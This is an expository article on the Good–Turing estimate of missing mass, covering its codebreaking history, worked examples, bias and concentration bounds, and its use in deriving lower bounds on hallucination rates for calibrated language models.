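# Good–Turing estimation of missing mass and the lower bounds it gives on language model hallucination

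## The probability of what has not yet been seen

The Good–Turing estimate uses a sample to estimate the total probability of items that the sample does not contain. It is the number of items that occur exactly once, divided by the size of the sample. Alan Turing devised the method for codebreaking in the Second World War, and it is named after him and his assistant I. J. Good. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala argued that, under certain assumptions, a count of the facts seen exactly once gives a lower bound on how often this happens.

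Suppose someone has read a million documents, each stating one fact, such as what somebody had for lunch or a person's date of birth. Some facts appeared many times, others appeared in two or three documents, and 200,000 appeared in only one. How likely is the next document to state a fact that none of the million stated?

The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next document contains a new fact is the number of singletons, or facts seen exactly once, divided by the number of documents. Here that is 200,000 divided by a million, or 20%. Every singleton was new when it appeared and has not been repeated since, so a sample with many singletons probably comes from a source with much left unseen. Using observed frequencies instead would give a fact found in 50 of the million documents a probability of 50 in a million, and would give all unseen facts together a probability of zero.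 Zero is too low because, if the documents came in no particular order, new facts were still appearing near the end of the sample, and there is no reason to expect them to stop at the millionth document.

The million documents are the *sample*. They are *independent draws* if the collector got each one separately from the same unchanging distribution, like pulling slips from an urn and putting each one back before the next pull. A *singleton* is an item that occurs exactly once in the sample. The *missing mass* is the total probability, under the distribution that produced the sample, of everything absent from the sample. The collector cannot calculate it without knowing the distribution. The Good–Turing estimate is a guess at the missing mass based only on the number of singletons and the sample size.

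Missing mass is the total probability of all unseen things, and it can be small even when there are many of them. Shakespeare's known works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 occur only once. From these counts, Efron and Thisted (1976) estimated that he knew at least about 35,000 other words, more than he used in the works. Yet the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 14,376 divided by 884,647, or 1.6%, so we would expect fewer than two in every hundred words of a newly found Shakespeare text to be absent from the known works.

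### Codebreakers and butterflies

Turing needed the estimate for the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, tells the story from declassified papers. Before sending a message, a German operator picked a group of three letters from a book and enciphered it with one of nine tables. To work out which table was in use that day, Turing's section at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, tried all nine on the intercepted groups. Operators favoured groups at the top of a block on the page, so the right table was likely to be the one that turned the intercepts into popular groups.

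To score the tables, the codebreakers needed a probability for each of the 17,576 possible groups, which they had to estimate from limited traffic. Using observed frequencies would have given every unseen group a probability of zero, ruling out the correct table the first time an operator picked a new group. Turing noticed that the estimate for a group could use both its own count and the numbers of different groups seen once, seen twice, and so on.

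Good first published the method, with Turing's permission, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). He credited Turing with the main formula, but wrote about animal species and gave no hint of ciphers. According to Zabell, the journal departed from its custom by leaving out Good's employer, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Good dated the idea to 1940 or 1941. By then he could mention Turing's wartime work in public, but could not yet describe how this part of it had been used. He disclosed the connection with naval Enigma only in 2000.

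The non-military examples in Good's 1953 paper include word counts and chess openings. A sample of American newspaper English contained 43,989 running words, of which 6,001 were different. Good estimated that a foreigner who learned all 6,001 would still find about 6.7% of the words he read unfamiliar. For chess, Good took 385 games from the *British Chess Magazine* of 1951 and treated two openings as the same only if their first six moves matched. This gave 174 openings, 126 of them singletons. A player who had learned all 174 could expect to recognise the opening in about 67% of future games.

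The chess figures also show where the probability for unseen openings comes from. Each of the 126 singletons made up 0.26% of the 385-game sample, but Good estimated their average frequency in the wider population of games at only about 0.1%. Openings missing from the sample have an observed frequency of zero, and the observed frequency of those that appeared once is correspondingly too high on average.

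Naturalists had already studied a related question, which ecologists call the unseen-species problem. Steven Corbet of the British Museum had a collection of Malayan butterflies from 620 species. His table in *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) lists 118 species with a single specimen, 74 with two and 44 with three. The usual story is that Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years of trapping would bring, and that the answer was about 75. That answer is a number of species, while the Good–Turing estimate is the probability that the next observation will be of a new one. Both are calculated from the number of species seen once, twice and so on.

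Corbet's specimens are not independent draws from the butterflies of Malaya, because once the collector had 24 of a common species, he no longer took every one he saw. Dividing the 118 singletons by the number of specimens kept would therefore overestimate the missing mass, since the denominator should also include the common butterflies he let go.

### A language model as a distribution over texts

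The butterfly problem is closely related to language modelling because a language model is a probability distribution over texts. It assigns a probability to every possible text and generates text by drawing from that distribution. In practice it generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probabilities of the successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole text. As Kalai and Vempala point out, any system that can predict the next word can therefore also generate text, and vice versa.

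A model that predicts text well can still write falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. If someone is typing that sentence on a phone, "sandwich" and "salad" are both helpful suggestions after "tuna". But a program that makes up whole sentences of this sort will nearly always write something false, because nearly all combinations of person, dish, place and day never happened. Developers first train a model to predict text, using an enormous collection of it. This stage is called pretraining, and the lower bound on hallucination applies to the resulting model.

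Any model that gives every text a nonzero probability will occasionally write a falsehood. If these falsehoods are rare enough, they don't matter, so the argument needs a lower bound on their rate, which it derives from *calibration*.

The statistician A. P. Dawid introduced calibration in 1982 using the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 10% of the days given a 10% chance, and so on for every other forecast probability. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

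A language model is calibrated at the one-in-a-million level if the statements it would produce about once in a million documents also occur, on average, about once in a million documents of the kind that people write and the model learned from. The probability here is a frequency in human writing, not the model's confidence that a statement is true. Readers who know calibration from weather forecasts or exams can easily confuse the two.

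Kalai and Vempala test calibration on pieces of information because testing it on single words would show very little. A trigram model, an older type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two, is naturally calibrated word by word, yet it rarely misleads anyone because its output is mostly gibberish.

There is some reason to expect pretraining to produce calibrated models, because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies of real text. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, before and after further training meant partly to reduce hallucination. That training made calibration worse, which fits their argument, but calibration on exam answers is a different property from calibration on the statements in freely written text.

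### Facts that no rule can supply

The argument applies only to what Kalai and Vempala call *factoids*, which are plausible, arbitrary pieces of information that may be true (facts) or false (hallucinations). "Arbitrary" means that no rule determines whether the information is true. Someone who has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair before. But nobody can work out what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, so that information is available only if a document recorded it.

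Birthdays are of the same kind. They are the main example in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which extends the argument to questions and to models that may decline to answer. The paper contrasts birthdays with spelling, where a good model learns the regularities and makes few mistakes. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, and knowing a thousand other people's birthdays does not help a model find the right one.

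No rule makes Canberra the capital of Australia, so the fact is about as arbitrary as a birthday. Yet models rarely get capitals wrong, as Kalai and colleagues observe, because the training data repeat them many times. This kind of error arises only when a fact both follows from no rule and appears at most once in the training data.

By this reasoning, language models should rarely cite articles that do not exist, yet this is one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical necessity for invented references and look for the cause elsewhere, perhaps in a model's limited capacity to store its training data.

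Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to expect that some facts appear only once even in a training collection that takes in much of the web. First, developers work hard to remove duplicates. Second, in many kinds of data with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones, a constant share of the items occurs exactly once however large the collection grows. These facts are easy to overlook because well-known ones come to mind first, but they include unremarkable details from pages that no one copied, such as the minutes of public meetings.

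### The claim and the steps towards it

Kalai and Vempala argue that a calibrated language model should invent arbitrary facts at about the rate at which such facts appear exactly once in its training data. In their example, half of all posts about people's lunches occur once, so a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it reports. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to answering questions. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

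The "must" in Kalai and Vempala's title applies only to calibrated models. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would predict text badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the later work, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and Vempala also say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, and that developers already give up some calibration after pretraining to reduce falsehoods.

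Deriving a lower bound on hallucination from a table of counts takes several steps. The steps that concern only sampling are ordinary statistics and apply to moths as well as documents. The step from unseen facts to false statements needs assumptions about facts and about models, and these can fail.

1. Compute the estimate from the number of items seen once, and see why singletons are the right thing to count.
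2. Put a margin of error on it. The missing mass is a definite but unknown number, and any one sample can mislead.
3. Check that the sample is close enough to independent draws. Reposts and copied pages can spoil a collection of documents as surely as a selective collector spoils a collection of butterflies.
4. Turn missing mass into falsehood. Calibration obliges the model to give unseen factoids roughly the probability they have in real text. Two further assumptions then make most of what it writes there false: false factoids far outnumber true ones, and the training data hold no clue as to which of the unseen ones are true.
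5. Carry the result over to questions, where the model may say that it does not know.
6. Count once-seen facts in actual training data and compare the count with the errors that models make. This is harder than it sounds, because someone has to decide when two differently worded sentences state the same fact.

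## Computing the estimate from a table of counts

We compute the estimate by counting how often each item occurs in the sample, and then how many items share each frequency. Suppose ten documents each state one person's birthday, in this order: Ana, Ben, Carla, Ana, Dev, Ben, Ema, Ana, Carla, Finn. Ana's birthday occurs three times, Ben's and Carla's twice each, and the other three once each.

| Times a fact occurs | Number of such facts | Documents stating them |
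|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

The last column adds up to the sample size, which is a useful check. The Good–Turing estimate is the three singletons divided by the ten documents, or 0.3, so there is roughly a 30% chance that the next document will state a birthday that none of the ten stated. An easy mistake is to divide by the six different facts in the sample, which gives 0.5, the share of those facts that occurred once.

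The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of items that occur exactly once and n is the sample size. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, calculated it for 30,902 stretches of recorded English speech, sorted by their pattern of consonants and vowels. In that sample, 120 patterns occurred once, so the estimate was 120/30,902, or 0.0039. This implies that about 39 of another 10,000 stretches would have a pattern missing from the sample.

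The estimate is 0 for a sample with no singletons and 1 for a sample in which every item occurs exactly once. Even an estimate of 1 is reasonable for a large sample. If thousands of draws produce no repeats, the items seen so far almost certainly make up a tiny part of the source.

### Leaving one out

The direct way to find out how much a sample has missed is to draw more items and see how many are new. Someone who has only the ten documents can imitate this by setting each one aside in turn and checking whether the other nine state the same fact. The fact is new to the other nine exactly when it is a singleton. Dev's birthday counts as new because only one document states it, while Ben's does not because a second document also states it. Three of the ten documents contain a singleton, so the Good–Turing estimate is three out of ten.

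This test is fair if the draws are independent, because any of the ten documents is then equally likely to have come last. Maurer (2022) derives the estimate this way in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*. Each trial alone is a very crude estimate, because its result can only be 0 or 1, but averaging over all the draws makes the estimate steadier. The test is no longer fair when neighbouring draws depend on each other. *Just Wing It* (2024) studies sources in which each draw tends to repeat the previous one, and shows that the estimate can then stay wrong however long the sequence grows.

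Holding one draw back is essential. Without this step, the estimate would be the share of the ten documents that state a fact absent from all ten, which is always zero. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) treats missing mass as a standard case in which this naive method fails and leaving one out works. It proves that leaving one out works for a class of such questions, roughly those whose answer hardly changes when one draw is removed. It also gives a problem for which the naive method works and leaving one out does not.

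Counting the documents that stated something new when they arrived usually gives too high an estimate, because the early documents had little to repeat. The first document always counts as new, whatever the source. In the birthday sample, six documents count as new, one for each different fact, which gives an estimate of 0.6. Maurer also studies this count and reduces the problem by using only the last part of the sample. Leaving one out avoids the problem by treating every draw as if it had come last.

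### The average error

Each leave-one-out trial compares a document with nine others, but we want the missing mass after ten documents. Nine documents leave slightly more unseen than ten do, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. This average error is called the *bias*, and a short calculation shows how large it can be.

Take an item with probability p. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Whenever that happens, the item adds p to the missing mass. Adding up over all items gives

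expected missing mass = sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The same item is a singleton if one draw hits it and the other n − 1 miss it. There are n choices for the draw that hits, so the probability is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of singletons. Dividing by the sample size removes the n in front:

expected estimate = sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is exactly the expected missing mass of a sample with one draw fewer. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, trace this relation to Good and Turing. Subtracting the expected missing mass from the expected estimate leaves

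bias = sum of p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

No term in this sum is negative, so the estimate is never too low on average. The sum equals the expected total probability of the singletons, divided by n. Multiplying each item's chance of being a singleton by its probability p and adding the products gives that expected total, and dividing by n gives the sum. A total probability is at most 1, so the bias is at most 1/n. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, prove this bound as a case of a more general theorem. The proof requires independent draws but makes no assumption about how many kinds of item exist or how common each one is.

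Suppose we make 1,000 draws from 1,000 equally likely items, so each item has p = 0.001. The expected missing mass is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 0.3677, and the expected estimate is 0.999 to the power 999, or 0.3681. On average, about 368 items never turn up and about 368 turn up once, so the number of singletons closely approximates the number of absent items. The bias is 0.0004, below the limit of 1/n = 0.001.

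No other distribution gives a larger bias for 1,000 draws. An item is most likely to be a singleton when its probability p is 1/n, and for a large sample that chance is about 0.37. The expected total probability of the singletons is therefore at most about 0.37, and the bias is at most about 0.37/n. Authors usually quote the simpler limit of 1/n, which is good enough for most purposes. For a million documents, it is 0.0001 of a percentage point.

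Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination depends on the missing mass being at least a certain size, so an estimate that is too high could make the bound too high as well. They therefore have to allow for the bias, but the allowance is tiny when the training collection is large. It is also much smaller than the random error in a single sample, because the number of singletons varies by chance between samples.

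Correcting the bias therefore helps little. McAllester and Schapire describe a correction that subtracts 2N₂/(n(n − 1)) from the estimate. For the ten birthdays, this subtracts 4/90 and lowers the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.26. The remaining bias is at most 2/(n(n − 1)), but they judge the improvement insignificant because the random variation is so much larger.

A bias of at most 1/n may still be large compared with a very small missing mass. *Finite sample properties of the mean occupancy counts and probabilities* (2016) makes this point about bounds on the bias in general. With 10,000 draws from the 1,000 equally likely items, the expected missing mass is only 0.000045, less than half of 1/n. The actual bias is about a thousandth of the missing mass, but someone who knew only the sample size and the general limit could not tell that.

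We can bound the expected missing mass from the sample size alone, without counting, only if we know something about the source. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) shows that if the number of kinds is known, the expected missing mass is at most that number divided by 2.718 times the number of draws. For 1,000 kinds and 10,000 draws, the bound is about 3.7%, whatever the individual probabilities. If the number of kinds is unlimited, the expected missing mass still shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but the paper proves that it can do so arbitrarily slowly. Even a collection of a trillion documents could in principle leave almost all of the probability unseen, so we have to look at the singletons to find out.

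### Items seen more than once

Turing's method also gives a probability for the items that did occur. Good recalled in 1953 that Turing had given him the formula "together with an intuitive demonstration". A leave-one-out argument is enough to derive it.

Hold back one draw as before, and ask how often its item occurs among the rest. It occurs r times among the rest exactly when it occurs r + 1 times in the full sample. There are Nᵣ₊₁ items of that kind, and together they account for (r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁ draws. So the estimated probability that the next draw will be one of the items seen r times is (r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁/n. Sharing this equally among the Nᵣ items seen r times gives

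probability of each item seen r times = (r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁ / (n Nᵣ).

For r = 0, the formula gives N₁/n as the total probability of all unseen items, which is the estimate of the missing mass. Unseen items get the share of the sample that belonged to singletons, singletons get the share that belonged to items seen twice, and so on, so the total is still 1.

The estimate is often easier to understand as an *adjusted count*, (r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁/Nᵣ, which replaces the observed count r. In the example of 1,000 draws from 1,000 equally likely items, we expect about 368 items to occur once, 184 twice and 61 three times. The adjusted count of an item seen once is 2 × 184/368, or 1. For an item seen twice it is 3 × 61/184, again about 1. Both are right, since each item should occur once on average. The observed frequency of an item seen twice would overestimate its probability by a factor of two.

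Those are average counts, and real ones are less regular. Gale and Sampson give figures for Chinese nouns with the plural suffix *men*. The sample contained 6,551 occurrences of 683 different nouns. There were 268 singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 4.1%. The raw formula gives these adjusted counts:

| Times seen | Number of nouns | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 268 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 112 | 1.88 |
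| 3 | 70 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 41 | 2.93 |
| 5 | 24 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 14 | 7.50 |

The first five adjusted counts look reasonable because each is somewhat lower than the observed count. The sixth is higher, because 15 nouns happened to occur seven times and only 14 occurred six times. This would make a noun seen six times more than twice as common as one seen five times. The result is even worse for the most common noun, *rénmen* ("people"), which gets an adjusted count of zero because it occurred 1,918 times and no noun occurred 1,919 times. Ana's birthday would also get a probability of zero in the sample of ten.

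The formula is exact when it uses the expected number of items at each count, but we have only the observed numbers. At high counts, most of these are 0 and a few are 1. Users of the method therefore *smooth* the table, replacing the irregular numbers with a steady curve. Much of Good's paper is about how to do this, and Gale and Sampson propose a simple version. They first spread each isolated number over the gaps around it, then plot the results against the counts on logarithmic scales. In about a dozen sets of language data they examined, the points fall close to a straight line. Starting from the lowest count, they use the raw numbers until the results no longer differ significantly from those given by the line, and they use the line from then on. Finally, they rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. In the speech sample, this method lowers the count of the most common pattern only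 from 7,846 to about 7,839, while a pattern seen once gets an adjusted count of 0.76.

Gale and Sampson also checked the formula on pairs of neighbouring words in 44 million words of news reports. They assigned each pair at random to one of two halves and used the counts in the first half to predict those in the second. About two million different pairs occurred once in the first half. The formula gave them an adjusted count of 0.446, and they occurred 0.448 times on average in the second half. For pairs seen up to nine times, every prediction was within 1% of the average count in the second half. This strongly supports the arithmetic, but the random split ensured that both halves came from the same source, which a collector of documents cannot assume.

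The estimate of the missing mass needs no smoothing, because N₁ is the only Nᵣ it uses. In data with many rare items, N₁ is usually the largest number in the table and has the smallest relative sampling error. A lower bound on hallucination based on this estimate therefore avoids smoothing, the most awkward part of Good's method.

### Laplace's add-one rule

An older way to keep unseen items from getting a probability of zero is to add one to every count. Berend and Kontorovich trace this method to Laplace in 1814 and say it is apparently the earliest smoothing method. If there are s kinds of item in all, an item seen r times gets probability (r + 1)/(n + s), and each unseen item gets 1/(n + s).

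The rule requires us to know s. If there are 20 people whose birthdays the documents might state, 14 of them are missing from the sample of ten, and add-one gives them a total probability of 14/30, or 47%. If there are 1,000 people, the total rises to 98%. The documents are the same in both cases, so the Good–Turing estimate remains 30%. For facts such as what people had for lunch, nobody could know s.

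The add-one rule can be inaccurate even when s is known. In the example of 1,000 equally likely items, it gives each of the roughly 368 unseen items a probability of 1/2,000, for a total of about 18%, half the true value.

The error from add-one can be far larger when most kinds are very rare. Gale and Sampson describe a collection of 34,204 noun phrases, classified by a grammatical scheme that allows 1,944 types. Only 74 occurred, 12 of them once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 12/34,204, or 0.035%, whereas add-one gives the 1,870 unseen types a total of 5.2%. At 5.2%, about one in twenty further phrases would be of a new type, which is hard to believe when the whole collection contains only 74 types.

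Gale and Sampson also compared methods on artificial texts, where they knew the true probabilities. They generated twenty texts of 100,000 words each, with vocabularies of between 5,000 and 100,000 words. Instead of add-one they tested the similar rule of adding one half, and they applied it with the true vocabulary size. The rule's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about three, compared with about 1.15 for their smoothed Good–Turing method. The words in these texts were independent draws, and they expected larger errors in real language. Good suggested to them that additive rules might still suit cases with few kinds of item, perhaps fewer than fifty, such as the letters of an alphabet.

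Add-one gives a probability for each unseen item, while Good–Turing gives only their total, which the user has to decide how to divide. Gale and Sampson advise against equal shares when the items have parts that also occur elsewhere. From the frequencies of separate grammatical features, they estimated that one unseen type of noun phrase, as in "my son and he were room-mates", was several thousand times as likely as another, the exclamation "These dead!". An unseen birthday has no parts that could be used this way.

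## Putting a margin of error on the estimate

On average, the Good–Turing estimate exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n. But a collector has only one sample, and both the estimate and the missing mass depend on that sample. Even when the source stays the same, different samples leave different items unseen. In an opinion poll, only the estimate varies, because the share of voters who support a party doesn't depend on which voters the pollster calls.

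In the earlier example of 1,000 draws from 1,000 equally likely items, on average about 368 items are absent and about 368 occur once. The standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) is about 10 for the number of absent items and about 15 for the number of singletons. The two counts usually move in opposite directions. If a draw repeats a singleton instead of hitting a new item, the new item stays absent, which raises the missing mass, and the sample has two fewer singletons, which lowers the estimate. The difference between the two counts therefore has a standard deviation of about 25, so the estimate is typically wrong by about 2.5 percentage points.

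To get a margin of error that holds for any source, we show that the estimate and the missing mass each stay near their own averages, then allow for the gap between those averages, which is at most 1/n. A result showing that a random quantity is rarely far from its average is called a *concentration inequality*. Below, δ is the probability of failure we accept, so δ = 0.01 for 99% confidence, and ln is the natural logarithm.

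### How far the estimate strays

The estimate is the easier of the two because no single draw affects it much. In the sample of ten birthdays, Dev's, Ema's and Finn's each occur once. If we replace the document about Dev with a second one about Ema, Dev's birthday disappears from the sample and Ema's is no longer a singleton. The number of singletons falls from three to one, and the estimate from 0.3 to 0.1. Any replacement lowers the count of one item and raises the count of one other, so it changes the number of singletons by at most two and the estimate by at most 2/n.

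McDiarmid's inequality applies to any quantity with this property. Suppose we calculate f from n independent draws, and replacing the i-th draw changes f by at most cᵢ, whatever the other draws are. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

f ≤ average of f + √(ln(1/δ) × (c₁² + … + cₙ²)/2).

The same margin applies below the average, again with probability at least 1 − δ. For the Good–Turing estimate, every cᵢ is 2/n, so the squares add up to 4/n and the margin is

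√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

For a million documents and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A million changes of 2/n in the same direction could move the estimate from 0 to 1. But the effects of independent draws go in both directions and mostly cancel, so the margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

### Why the missing mass is harder

If half of all documents state the same fact and a sample contains only one of them, replacing that document raises the missing mass by up to 0.5. In 10,000 draws, the probability of such a sample is less than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰, but McDiarmid's inequality uses the largest change that replacing one draw could cause in any possible sample, however improbable. With every cᵢ equal to 0.5, it gives a margin of about 76 at 99% confidence, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

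McAllester and Schapire dealt with this in 2000 by setting a threshold. With high probability, every item more common than the threshold appears in the sample and so adds nothing to the missing mass. That leaves the rarer items, and changing one draw changes their contribution by at most twice the threshold, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. But the threshold has to be well above 1/n for the sample to be likely to include all the common items. For a million documents at 99% confidence, it is about 39/n, which gives a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. An estimate of 20% would then guarantee only that the missing mass is between 6.5% and 33.5%.

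They also proved a much tighter bound on how far the missing mass can exceed the estimate. With the same million documents, the excess is unlikely to be more than 1.1 percentage points. They left open whether a similar bound limits how far the missing mass can fall below the estimate, which is what a lower bound on hallucination needs.

McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, took a different approach that covers both directions. They gave each item an indicator that equals 1 if the item is absent from the sample and 0 otherwise. The missing mass is the sum of these indicators, each multiplied by its item's probability. There are good tools for sums of independent terms, but these terms are dependent. Each of the n draws must produce some item, so if one item is absent, the others are more likely to be present.

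This kind of dependence, called *negative association*, makes large deviations less likely, because when one part of the sum is too high, the rest tends to be low. Suppose we take two groups of indicators with none in common, and from each group calculate a number that never falls when more of its items are absent. The indicators are negatively associated if, for every such choice of groups and numbers, the average of the product of the two numbers is at most the product of their averages.

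The usual way to show that a sum rarely gets large is to bound the average of e raised to a multiple of the sum. That expression is a product with one factor for each item, and under negative association its average is at most the product of the separate averages. McAllester and Ortiz could therefore treat the indicators as independent, and any bound they obtained this way also held for the actual indicators.

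The items still differ hugely in weight, since one may have a probability of a half and another one of a billionth. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result for independent sums, bounds the variation using the sum of the squared weights. An item with probability 0.5 always adds 0.25 to that sum, so a larger sample doesn't shrink the margin. McAllester and Ortiz list four other standard inequalities, including McDiarmid's, that also fail for such uneven sums. A useful inequality must account for how unlikely a common item is to be absent from the sample.

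For upward deviations, they used one that Kearns and Saul had published in 1998. In the form needed here, it lets us treat an indicator that equals 1 with probability q as if its variance were at most 1/(2 ln(1/q)), which is small when q is tiny. An item with probability p is absent from all n draws with probability at most e⁻ⁿᵖ, so ln(1/q) is at least np. Multiplying the variance by the squared weight p² gives at most

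p²/(2np) = p/(2n).

Adding this up over all items gives at most 1/(2n), because the probabilities add up to 1. The number of items and their individual probabilities have dropped out of the calculation, and this is why the result holds for every distribution. A common item has a large weight but is almost never absent, while a rare one is often absent but has a small weight. The resulting bound is

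probability that the missing mass exceeds its average by ε or more ≤ e^(−nε²).

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *On the concentration of the missing mass*, simplified and sharpened these results and gave a rigorous proof of the Kearns–Saul inequality. Their bound for downward deviations is

probability that the missing mass is below its average by ε or more ≤ e^(−1.92nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ turns each bound into a margin. For a million documents at 99% confidence, the missing mass is at most 0.21 percentage points above its average, and at most 0.15 below it. Both margins are smaller than the estimate's 0.3 points, so the missing mass has the tighter bounds even though it was harder to analyse.

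### Combining the bounds

Kalai and Vempala put these results together in an appendix. The missing mass could be smaller than the estimate because it is below its average, because the estimate is above its average, or because of the bias. They allow each of the two chance deviations a failure probability of δ/2:

1. The missing mass is below its average by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(1.92n)), except with probability δ/2.
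2. The average estimate exceeds the average missing mass by at most 1/n. This always holds.
3. The estimate is above its average by at most √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), except with probability δ/2.

The probability that at least one of the chance deviations is too large is at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ, even though both depend on the same sample. Adding the three amounts, and using 1/√1.92 + √2 < 2.14, gives

missing mass ≥ estimate − 1/n − 2.14 √(ln(2/δ)/n)

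with probability at least 1 − δ. For confidence levels of at least two thirds, they absorb the 1/n by raising 2.14 to √6, or about 2.45. The simpler one-sided bound is

missing mass ≥ estimate − √(6 ln(2/δ)/n).

The two-sided bound has to allow for deviations of both quantities in both directions, so each of the four gets a failure probability of δ/4. Kalai and Vempala use the weaker exponent nε² in both directions here. The margin for the missing mass is then √(ln(4/δ)/n), the margin for the estimate is √2 times as large, and the difference between the two quantities is at most

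1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant is 1 + √2, or about 2.414, rounded up. (Their proof gives it as at most 2.41, a slip that does not affect the result.)

At 99% confidence, the margins in percentage points are:

| Sample size | One-sided margin | Two-sided margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.056 | 0.059 |

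In the example of a million documents with 200,000 singletons, the estimate is 20%. The one-sided bound puts the missing mass at 19.4% or more, and the two-sided bound puts it between 19.4% and 20.6%. McAllester and Schapire's original two-sided margin was more than twenty times as wide.

The 99% describes how the method performs over repeated samples. For any source, at most one sample in a hundred will give an estimate that is off by more than the margin. Once a particular sample is drawn, its missing mass is a fixed number that is either within the margin of the estimate or outside it.

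The margin grows slowly as the required confidence rises, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million widens the one-sided margin for a million documents from 0.56 to 0.93 percentage points. Narrowing the margin is much harder, since halving it takes four times as many documents.

With small samples, the bounds are weak or even uninformative. The ten birthdays have a one-sided margin of 178 percentage points. For Good's 385 chess games, the estimated probability of an unseen opening was 33%, but the one-sided lower bound is only 4%, even if we treat the games as independent draws. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues derived a different bound on the missing mass that is stronger for small samples than existing bounds based on Good–Turing estimates. They wanted it for studying a classifier's error rate on cases that were not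 in its training set.

### The typical error

The margins above cover nearly all samples. To measure the typical error instead, statisticians average the squared difference between the estimate and the missing mass over all samples, which gives the *mean squared error*. Its square root is in the same units as the estimate. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for a large sample the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is approximately the average value of

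(1/n) × [2N₂/n + (N₁/n)(1 − N₁/n)],

where N₁ and N₂ are again the numbers of items seen once and twice. We can therefore gauge the likely error of an estimate from the same table of counts that produced it.

In a sample of 6,551 occurrences of Chinese nouns with the suffix *men*, 268 nouns occurred once and 112 occurred twice. For these counts, the formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.000011, whose square root is 0.0033. If the occurrences were independent draws, the estimate of 4.1% would typically be wrong by about a third of a percentage point. The two-sided margin at 99% confidence is 7.3 percentage points, more than twenty times as large, partly because the confidence level is much higher and partly because the margin must hold for every possible source.

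The largest mean squared error any source can produce is between about 0.608/n and 0.618/n, apart from terms that become negligible in large samples. The upper bound is the sum of the limits on the two terms in the formula's brackets. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the average of the first term is at most 1/2.718, or about 0.368. The second is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half the draws are singletons. No single source maximizes both terms, but a source with about 1.17 equally likely items per draw comes close, and its error of 0.608/n gives the lower bound.

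Skorski (2021) proved in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* that the lower figure is exact. No source gives a larger mean-squared error than equally likely items do, apart from a correction of order 1/n². He also worked out the worst case when the number of kinds is limited. If there are only a tenth as many kinds as draws, his formula gives a maximum of about 0.083/n, so the typical error is at most a little over a third of what it could be with unlimited kinds. The worst source in that case has one very common item and splits the remaining probability equally among the others.

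For a million documents, the root-mean-square error is at most √(0.608/n), or 0.078 percentage points. This gives a margin without any concentration results, because a squared error that averages at most 0.608/n can reach twenty times that value in at most one sample in twenty. The resulting margin at 95% confidence is 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.51 from Kalai and Vempala's two-sided formula, which is a concentration bound. At 99%, their formula gives the smaller margin, 0.59 points compared with 0.78. At higher confidence it is far better, because it depends on δ only through the logarithm.

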